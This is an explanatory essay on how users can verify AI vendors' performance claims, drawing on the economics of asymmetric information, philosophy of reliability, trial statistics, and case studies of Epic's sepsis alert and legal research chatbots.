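# Checking vendors' performance and safety claims for AI systems: what users can and cannot verify

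## What a user must know before letting an AI system act alone

An AI system acts alone when nobody checks each of its actions before it takes effect. Examples are a hospital alarm that pages a nurse, a car that drives with no one at the wheel, and a software agent (a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in many steps) that files documents on its own. The system's vendor is the company that makes or sells it, and its user is the person or organisation deciding whether to rely on it. Vendors publish figures for how accurate, safe or capable their systems are. Users must use those figures, tests and other people's experience to decide whether they can stop checking each action.

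The vendor usually holds most of the evidence. It knows what data went into the system, how the internal tests went and which customers complained, and it can change the product after the user has tested it. Economists have studied markets where sellers know more than buyers since 1970, and philosophers debate when a good record justifies relying on a process that nobody can inspect. Work in both fields helps with the user's problem, though it wasn't written for that purpose.

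### What "adequate" depends on

A system is adequate for autonomy when it is reliable enough to do a given task under given conditions without a person checking each action. That judgement depends on the task, the conditions, the failure rate, the consequences of a failure, and the chance that someone catches a failure in time.

Of the things a user must know, the conditions a system was designed for are the easiest to overlook. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) discusses KIARA, a German project developing a rescue robot for hazards such as dirty bombs. The robot maps the radiation around it, and its developers designed the map for radiation from solid objects. In a contaminated laboratory the source may not be solid, and a police officer who took the map at face value could be in serious danger. Gamma rays can also mask alpha and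 beta rays, which then do not appear on the map.

Let *p* be the probability that an action fails, *c* the chance that someone catches a failure in time, and *L* the loss if nobody does. The average loss per unchecked action is *p* × (1 − *c*) × *L*. If a check costs less than that, it is worth continuing to check.

The error rate a user can accept from the same agent depends on the consequences of its errors. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and a clerk can check each one for $2 and, for simplicity, finds every error. A wrong payment is $2,000, and the recipient sends the money back half the time. Dropping the check then saves money only if the agent gets fewer than 1 invoice in 500 wrong. If recipients never send the money back, the limit is 1 in 1,000. If the wrong payments are also ten times larger, it is 1 in 10,000. These limits are based on average losses, so the acceptable rate has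 to be lower still where a single failure could kill someone or ruin the firm.

Schmidt and Blatt reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They use a well-known example in which a driver who wants to make a deposit sees a long queue at the bank on a Friday and remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deposit means a small fine, most people would grant that the driver knows the bank will be open. If missing it would be a disaster, they would want the driver to check the opening hours. Schmidt and Blatt infer that a system needs to be more reliable when the moral stakes of its use are higher. Some philosophers deny that stakes can affect what a person knows, but a user deciding whether to delegate doesn't need to settle that dispute, because the arithmetic leads to the same choice either way.

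### One set of agents, many success rates

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, gives unusually detailed figures on how the company's own researchers use AI agents. Agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The 46% figure made the headlines, but the report also breaks success down by kind of work, and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives further rates.

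| Kind of work | Estimated success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users) | 25% |

A manager who knew only the 46% figure would trust the agents too little with one job and too much with another. Even the success rate for the specific task is not enough. A 25% success rate may be acceptable for writing serving code if an automatic test catches bad code within minutes and a failure wastes only the attempt, because the user can discard about three failures for each success. If an agent is watching a training run overnight and nobody will notice a missed fault until morning, 79% may be far too low. OpenAI's table shows how often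 the agents fail at each task, but the harm a failure does and the chance of catching it depend on how each team works, so an outsider cannot get them from the table.

Catching failures also takes work. According to TechRadar's account of the report, assignments can look complete and still contain mistakes that need substantial human correction. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), disclosed that over the previous six months more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. A vendor's success rate can easily fail to distinguish between agents working alone and agents steered by people.

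For the September figures, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it makes the overall success rate harder to determine. If one task in five had an uncertain outcome, a 50% success rate among the rest could mean anything from 40% to 60% overall. According to the writer Ramez Naam, OpenAI had updated its method by November. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that part of the rise since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they hand over.

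The length of task an AI agent can complete depends on the success rate the user requires. The evaluation organisation METR measures this length as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long each task takes a human expert, fits a curve relating that time to an agent's chance of success, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* applies the 80% standard to OpenAI's internal data and arrives at tasks of about 16 minutes. That figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests, so it rests partly on Naam's judgement. The same agents in the same month can succeed at nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks and at four in five tasks of about a quarter of an hour. The second figure is closer to what a user needs before letting an agent act alone, though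 for many jobs an 80% success rate is far too low.

### Testimony, testing and product history

A user can learn about a system through testimony, testing and product history. Testimony is what the vendor, a regulator or an outside evaluator tells the user about the system. An outside evaluator is a body other than the vendor and user that tests the system or reviews the vendor's evidence. Testing means running the system on chosen tasks and scoring the results against the correct answers, known as the ground truth. Product history is the record of how the system has performed and failed in real use.

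Testimony can pass on at most the evidence the speaker has. That may be a lot, since a vendor or a regulator can see internal logs that customers can't. But repeating a claim adds no evidence, so a press article that quotes a regulator quoting a vendor is backed only by the vendor's evidence. The philosopher Eamon Duede illustrates this with a physicist who accepts a theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it. The physicist is entitled to the belief, but only because someone competent has examined a proof.

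Testing can at best establish a failure rate for one version of the system on tasks like those in the test. Users can run tests themselves, on their own cases, without trusting anyone else. But a test covers only the tasks someone chose, and the most harmful failures often occur on tasks nobody thought to include.

A product's history can at best show how often the system fails in actual use, including in unusual cases. To work out that rate, the user needs a complete count of failures and a measure of how much the system was used, such as the number of patients, miles or tasks. Twelve failures would be alarming in a thousand uses but might not be in ten million. Often only the vendor knows how much the system was used, and failures that nobody notices are not counted. The history also covers only the versions people have used, which may not include the one now on sale.

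Schmidt and Blatt discuss a longer list, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek drew up in 2018: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Most of these fit easily into the same three kinds. Verification, validation and robustness analysis are forms of testing, the history of implementations is product history, and expert knowledge reaches most users as testimony.

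### Why vendors know more than users

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) describes the underlying problem using second-hand cars, where sellers know whether a car is good or a "lemon" and buyers do not. To use made-up prices, suppose buyers would pay $100 for a good product and $20 for a poor one, cannot tell them apart, and believe that half of those on sale are good. They will then offer at most $60. If a good product costs $70 to supply, its makers lose money on each sale and leave the market. Buyers notice that quality has fallen and offer less, until only lemons remain at $20, although many people would have paid $100 for a good product.

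Good vendors have trouble proving their quality because any AI vendor can publish the benchmarks (shared sets of test tasks) on which its system does well and say little about the rest. Buyers then cannot tell a strong system from one whose results were reported selectively. If buyers could verify claims and disclosure cost little, economic theory predicts a process called unraveling. The best vendor would disclose, and buyers would assume that every silent vendor was worse. The second best would then have a reason to disclose as well, and so on until only the worst vendor had anything to gain from silence.

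Wikisum, a collection of notes on social-science papers, lists guarantees, brand names, certification and licensing among the solutions to Akerlof's problem, in which sellers know more about quality than buyers do. Guarantees are the most relevant of these for AI, because a vendor that agrees to pay for failures has to believe that failures are rare. A vendor that advertises 99% accuracy but disclaims all liability in its contract gives the buyer less assurance than the advertisement suggests.

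Buyers cannot judge the quality of some goods even after using them. Economists call these credence goods, after a 1973 paper by Michael Darby and Edi Karni. Car repair is the usual example, because the owner of a repaired car still does not know whether it needed the new part. AI advice is often like this. *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) reports an experiment in which 1,263 participants did an estimation task with advice from an algorithm whose quality they could not verify. Explaining how the algorithm worked helped them recognise that it was biased, but their decisions got worse. Their decisions improved when the researchers revealed the correct answer after every round. A user who delegates a task to avoid doing it usually has no correct answer to compare with.

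*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, January 2026) reports the first test of the lemons problem itself on users of AI. In an artificial market, 330 people recruited online each made thirty decisions: ten on whether a skin image showed cancer, ten on whether to approve a loan, and ten on whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could answer alone or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%. Three, six or nine of the ten were lemons, depending on the participant's group. The pool changed after every decision, so nobody could find one good system and stick with it.

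The experiment also varied what people could see. Some saw only the systems' names, and others saw an accuracy label. The label was truthful but incomplete, because a third of the lemons scored well on accuracy but had poor training data. In the group with nine lemons, some people saw both accuracy and data quality, which together identified the good system with certainty.

People who saw only names delegated less when there were more lemons, but they adjusted far too little. They still delegated too rarely when lemons were scarce and too often when lemons were common. Their beliefs about the number of lemons barely improved over thirty rounds, although they learned after each decision whether it had been right. The accuracy label changed what people picked but not how often they delegated. With three lemons in the pool, people with the label earned the equivalent of about 1.2 more correct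 answers per ten decisions, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. With nine, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Bayes' rule accounts for much of that decline. If three of ten systems are lemons, all seven good systems and one lemon have a high label, so a system with a high label is good seven times in eight. If nine are lemons, the one good system and three lemons have a high label, so a system with that label is good only one time in four. How much a buyer can infer from a high accuracy figure therefore depends on how many poor products also have one, which a single vendor's page does not show.

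Even with full information, people who could identify a system that was right 90% of the time delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, and lost about five correct answers in thirty as a result. The experiment used a simplified market with fixed prices and no way for vendors to leave, so it tested how buyers behave when low-quality systems are already on the market, not Akerlof's spiral. The labels in the experiment were also truthful and free.

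### When a good record justifies reliance

Even when a user can obtain a good record for an AI system, philosophers disagree about whether that is enough. The debate starts from process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. On that view, an AI system with a strong score should be as good a source as any other.

Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that a test score alone is not enough to justify letting a deep learning model act without supervision. Deep learning's general reputation doesn't help, because nobody sees the countless failed attempts to train a reliable model. Users must therefore rely on the particular model's record, normally its accuracy on test data not used in training. Duede points out that training often yields many models that do equally well on the test but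 behave very differently in use, and the score can't distinguish them. In many domains, real data also have fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are individually rare but collectively quite common, so even a large test misses many of them. People can handle such gaps with a thermometer because they know the physics and therefore where it stops working, and with a human expert because the expert can give reasons that others can examine. Deep learning models are opaque, so users know neither where they stop working nor the reasons for their outputs.

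Duede assumes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning and looks for the justification in methods for probing what a model responds to, while admitting that these methods are immature.

Doctors prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands on the strength of trials, and Schmidt and Blatt mention clinical trials as a model for assessing AI systems. That model depends on later cases resembling the tested ones. Physiology more or less guarantees this for patients, and a system that reads one type of scan from one type of machine is in a similar position. An agent on the open web has no such guarantee, so Duede's objection that testing is too narrow seems right to me in that case.

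*Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (Buijsman, 2023) asks which cases should count when judging whether a system is reliable. Statisticians call this the choice of reference class. If every possible input counts, nearly every AI system is unreliable. One image model that Buijsman cites recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but got 97% of all possible poses wrong, mistaking an overturned school bus for a snowplough. People can still learn things from such models on ordinary roads, so Buijsman concludes that reliability must be measured over a smaller range of cases.

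Measuring a system's reliability only over "normal" cases does not work, because accuracy can differ widely among them. One system that classified faces by gender was about 99% accurate for white men and 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst. All those faces are normal, but an average over them would be too low for the first group and much too high for the second. Buijsman proposes measuring reliability over inputs similar to the one at hand, and over cases where the system gives, or should give, a similar answer. The second condition matters because a model may be good at recognising hammers and bad at recognising printers. The system must also succeed for a reason other than luck, for instance because its training data covered such cases.

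Buijsman concedes that somebody must decide how wide "similar" is, and that a range too narrow or too wide gives silly results. Duede's objection applies again here, because cases that look similar to a person are not always similar to the model. One model labelled a photograph of a yellow bus an ostrich after a tiny change that left it a bus to any human eye. A user can therefore draw a sensible boundary around "cases like mine" and still have the system fail inside it. Buijsman's answer seems good enough to act on when the user has plenty of scored cases from inside that boundary, but not when the boundary is a guess.

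Few users have those cases, or the skill to collect them. The philosophers Schmidt and Blatt therefore argue that most users, and nearly everyone else affected by a system, must depend on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against recognised standards under the scrutiny of other experts. The software in the KIARA robot may come from hundreds of developers, and a police officer cannot be expected to audit them. A certifier needs what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, which lists the main components, the design choices, the problems the developers foresaw and what they did about them, so vendors must show certifiers more than they show customers.

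This seems an accurate description of most users' position, but it mostly shifts the problem to the certifier. A certificate is testimony, so whoever issues it must have tested the system or seen its record on the right range of cases. The certifier has better access and more competence than most users, but faces the same doubts about rare events.

### How many clean trials are enough

Users who run their own trials often see no failures at all and take that as proof. There is a simple way to find out how much it proves. Suppose that each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Now look for the highest failure rate that a clean run has not made implausible, where "implausible" means that a system with that rate would have come through clean less than 5% of the time. That rate solves

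(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials with no failures, is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A run of 300 clean trials shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1%. A system that fails on 1% of tasks would still complete 300 without failing about one time in twenty. Twenty clean trials, a fairly typical pilot, are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. Showing that the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, or 600 days of testing at fifty tasks a day. The hypothetical invoice agent from earlier needs 1,500 clean payments in the mildest version of the example and 30,000 in the harshest. Testing for rare, deadly failures takes far more trials, which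 is why evidence about the safety of driverless cars comes in millions of miles.

If one trial fails, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7. The upper bound on the failure rate after 300 trials is then roughly 1.6%, and lowering it to 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials.

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent. If 300 trials consist of 30 invoices, each submitted ten times with small changes, the ten versions of an invoice may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 300 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

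The bound on the failure rate also assumes that the trials are representative of the cases the system will meet. If the user's cases fall into ten types that the system may handle differently, a 1% bound for each type takes 300 clean trials of each, or 3,000 in all. Test cases that were already in the training data are not representative, and users often cannot find out which those are. A trial counts as clean only if someone has compared the result with the ground truth, not merely because nobody complained.

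Finally, the bound applies only while the system and the world around it stay the same. If the vendor replaces the model after trial 300, the bound describes a product that the user no longer has. Changes in the world can also make the bound unreliable, even without an update. Buijsman recalls that models forecasting demand for shops worked well until the covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks and the forecasts became highly inaccurate.

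## Epic's sepsis alert: hospitals test the vendor's accuracy figure

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs look like those of many other illnesses, so hospitals want software that warns them. Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients, offers the Epic Sepsis Model. It uses information already in the record to give each adult patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

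Staff discover a false alarm when they check the patient, which takes a few minutes. If the model misses a patient who is developing sepsis, staff get no alert and have to notice the illness themselves. The hospital therefore needs to know how often the model misses cases before its nurses are reassured by the absence of an alert.

Epic developed its sepsis model on more than 400,000 patient encounters recorded at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Epic released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The evidence of its accuracy was a document that Epic calls a model brief, which only people with institutional access can open, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel,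 Crusco and colleagues, 2026). Epic also paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, described in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Such payments are not evidence of a model's quality, since a vendor with a poor model could offer them just as easily.

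### What the accuracy figure measures

Epic's brief put the model's AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and a model that assigns scores at random has an AUC of 0.5.

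People often mistake AUC for the share of patients the model gets right. Tech Brew (2021), for example, reported that Epic claimed to flag sepsis accurately 76% of the time and that researchers had found the model correct only 63% of the time. At a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, software that never raised an alert would be right about 93% of the time, but its AUC would be 0.5.

The AUC does not depend on the alert threshold, so it is useful for comparing models but does not show how many alerts a ward should expect or how many cases the alerts will miss. To measure those, a hospital has to choose a threshold and count. It can then calculate sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who get an alert, and positive predictive value, the share of patients with an alert who have sepsis. It can also measure the alert burden, the work the alerts create, which researchers often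 express as the number of patients staff must evaluate to find one case.

### What Michigan found

Researchers at the University of Michigan checked the model against their own hospital's records in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles et al., 2021). They used 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a hospitalisation as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code along with two signs of body-wide inflammation and one of organ dysfunction, all within six hours. Of the hospitalisations, 2,552 (7%) met this definition.

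The AUC was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.64. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases. For every 1,000 patients, after rounding, that works out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The sensitivity was therefore 33% and the positive predictive value 12%, so staff who responded to only one alert per patient would have to evaluate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they responded every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 evaluations to find one case, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

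Doctors were already treating most of the patients the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of them, about 5 per 1,000 hospitalisations, had not received antibiotics in time. The model raised about 38 alerts for each of these 183 patients.

The positive predictive value would be lower at a hospital with less sepsis, even if the model worked equally well there. If only 2% of patients developed sepsis, and the sensitivity and the rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis stayed the same, the positive predictive value would fall from 12% to about 4%.

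### Why the two figures differed

Epic and the Michigan study disagreed about what counted as sepsis and when it began. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior researcher, said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the university's health policy institute (IHPI), that Epic had not simply miscalculated. Epic had used cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices vary. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Epic had therefore built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it, although clinicians miss some cases.

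A study elsewhere that also used diagnosis codes to identify sepsis measured an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite it in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

The timing of the score matters because the model uses antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture and antibiotics, the score rises once the orders are in the record. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, the model appears to have predicted sepsis an hour ahead, but the score rose because the doctor already suspected it. Researchers call this label leakage.

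In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured how much this affected the results. They used 77,582 hospitalisations at the same Michigan hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and scored the model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
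|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order suggesting that a clinician suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model's accuracy looks excellent in the first row and is no better than chance in the last. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria, so the last row is the one that matters to a hospital that wants an early warning.

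Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the record also holds less information early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no data on doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is a smaller fall than the Epic model's but large enough to suggest that a lack of early data explains a good part of the Epic model's drop. The simple model also did almost as well as Epic's on predictions made before the criteria were met.

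The model's accuracy also varies between hospitals. A 2023 study ran it on more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, according to figures that Patel and colleagues obtained from the study's researchers, so all nine hospitals fell below Epic's range. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

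### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan study in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals do before deployment, and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. Epic said attending doctors and nurses would want a higher threshold, which produces fewer false alarms.

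The objection to the threshold of 6 is weak. It was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and a hospital committee had chosen it for the hospital's real alerts. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two thirds of the cases at 6 and would have missed more. The choice of threshold also doesn't affect the AUC.

Epic's better argument was that the model would likely have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. If each evaluation takes ten minutes, finding one of them takes a little over six hours of staff time. A hospital could reasonably spend that time for a chance to treat sepsis earlier, provided its staff keep responding to an alert that is wrong seven times out of eight.

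Epic's spokesperson also told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis deaths had fallen by 22% at the health system Prisma Health after it adopted the model. Comparisons before and after an alarm is introduced are hard to interpret. Dutta and colleagues discuss one that found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis, and warn that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate among recorded cases without saving anyone. Better evidence comes from a randomised trial in the emergency department at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which found that patients got antibiotics faster with Epic's warning system, as Siwicki reported in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*. An alarm with mediocre accuracy can still help if the hospital responds to it well, but such results reflect the hospital's whole procedure and don't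 confirm the accuracy figure in the brief.

Epic added that customers have "complete transparency" into the model. Customers could read more about it than outsiders could, but the accuracy information they saw still came from Epic and was based on three health systems other than their own.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in August 2022. The company had started work on it in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. The new version uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which is based on organ dysfunction around the time that clinicians suspect an infection. Hospitals can also train it on data from their own past patients, and Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters.

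This time the vendor's figure has held up. Epic reported an AUC between 0.83 and 0.86 at three sites. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory and 0.92 at MetroHealth. Leakage is also much less of a problem. When they counted only predictions made before a clinician's first relevant order, the AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90, and the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

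The published AUCs of 0.63 for the old version and 0.92 for the new one aren't directly comparable. The 2021 study covered patients admitted to hospital, while the newer ones also include people who visited the emergency department and went home. Most of those people are easy to rank as low risk, which raises the AUC. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in the Boston area, Dutta and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.89 over all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In the study of four health systems, which tested both versions on the same patients, the old one had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, but by less than the difference between 0.63 and 0.92.

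The definition of sepsis also affects the score. Dutta and colleagues graded one set of predictions for 198,494 encounters against three common definitions.

| Definition | Cases | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3, common in research and used to train the model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1, from Medicare's hospital quality measure | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event, the CDC's surveillance definition | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% |

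A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model on the same patients, depending on which definition of sepsis it used. The definition with the highest AUC gives a lower positive predictive value than Sepsis-3 because fewer patients meet it.

Sepsis-3 counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered a culture and antibiotics. If nobody treated a patient's sepsis, the ground truth therefore labels the patient as not having sepsis, and the test cannot show whether the model would have caught the case. Reading patient records by hand would recover some of these cases but would take a great deal of work.

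False alarms remain common. Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of cases, which gave a positive predictive value between 13% and 26%. Per 1,000 encounters, Michigan would get roughly 190 alerts to catch 25 cases, and MetroHealth about 50 to catch 11. The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory's setting.

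The 60% figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available yet, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases began in that window. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of the hospital's sepsis cases.

### Who can run this check

Mass General Brigham tested the new version in a way that other hospitals could copy. It trained the model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient, but the hospital stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. Afterwards the researchers extracted the outcomes from the records, checked 35 randomly chosen patients by hand to make sure the extraction worked, and compared the outcomes with the scores.

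Hiding the scores from doctors during a test prevents alerts from influencing the diagnoses they are judged against. Once alerts go live, a doctor may respond to one by ordering a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition. The alert then counts as correct partly because it prompted those orders. Wong, Currey and colleagues collected their data after the alerts had gone live and acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not change at their sites.

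Patel and colleagues recommend at least a silent trial before any clinical use. In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson says that local validation is consistent with the guidance the company gives customers. But Wong, Currey and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally. As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one. Small hospitals may not have 35,000 past encounters to train on, or staff who can do the analysis. Hospitals also need to repeat their tests. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* reports that alerts jumped when covid-19 arrived, although the hospitals had fewer patients.

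Still, a large hospital is unusually well placed to check its vendor. It can do this without seeing inside the model because it has the scores, the records of what happened to each patient, and thousands of cases. With 2,552 cases of sepsis, the Michigan researchers could estimate that the model's sensitivity was between about 31% and 35%.

A nurse who looks after 300 such patients in a year would see about 54 of them trigger an alert, and would soon learn that most alerts are false. About 20 of the 300 would have sepsis, and perhaps 7 of those would trigger an alert. Even with careful notes on all 20, the nurse could only place the alert's sensitivity somewhere between 15% and 59%. The rule of three similarly limits what a nurse who sees no misses can conclude. A patient has only their own case to go on and usually doesn't know there is a score.

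## Legal research tools: accuracy claims with no stated measure

Epic's accuracy figure had a known definition, so hospitals with good records could recalculate it. Vendors of legal research assistants, which are chatbots that answer legal questions and cite cases and statutes in support, made bolder claims without defining them. Lawyers had reason to be wary of these tools, because a New York lawyer had faced sanctions in 2023 for citing cases that ChatGPT had "hallucinated", or made up.

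LexisNexis, one of the two companies that dominate legal research in the US, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its assistant, Lexis+ AI. Casetext claimed that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw and bought Casetext, told customers that it avoided hallucinations. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw products, said in a February 2024 interview that the company's method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) collected these claims and found no published evidence for any of them.

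These tools use retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches a database for documents that resemble the question, then gives extracts to a language model, which draws on them to write the answer. This helps with facts such as the year of an obscure case, which a model working from memory might guess. But the search can return a case from the wrong state or one that a later court overruled, and the model can misread a case that does apply.

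### What "hallucination-free" could mean

Vendors used the word "hallucination" in different ways. One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only references to cases or laws that do not exist. Another defined hallucinations as answers that "sound plausible but are completely false". LexisNexis's promise was only that its links would lead to real documents.

Magesh and colleagues tested how much that promise guarantees by asking Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It named a real case that a different judge had decided. The link was real, so the answer met the promise. A tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, in every answer would also meet it. When LexisNexis released a second version in 2024, it wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but hallucination-free links. That promise is useful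 to a lawyer worried about citing a fictitious case, but it does not guarantee that the answer is right.

### The Stanford test

The researchers, from Stanford and Yale, wrote or collected 202 questions. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam practice. Seventy had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because courts in different regions disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts such as a judge's name, and 22 had a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from someone's solar panels. The researchers registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running the test, so that they could not choose questions the tools got wrong.

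The researchers put the questions to Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own guides and articles. For comparison, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the same questions without giving it any documents.

Graders with legal expertise then marked every answer by hand. An answer with any false information counted as a hallucination. If the answer was correct, the graders checked whether its citations supported it. Suppose a tool correctly answers that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, the answer is accurate. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, the answer is a hallucination because the source does not support it. If it cites nothing, the answer is incomplete. Refusals to answer also counted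 as incomplete. A fourth person re-marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with 85% of those marks.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated no more often than Lexis+ AI overall, mainly because it rarely gave a full answer. When it did, the answer was wrong or wrongly sourced nearly half the time. GPT-4 hallucinated more than any of the three legal tools, so retrieval helped.

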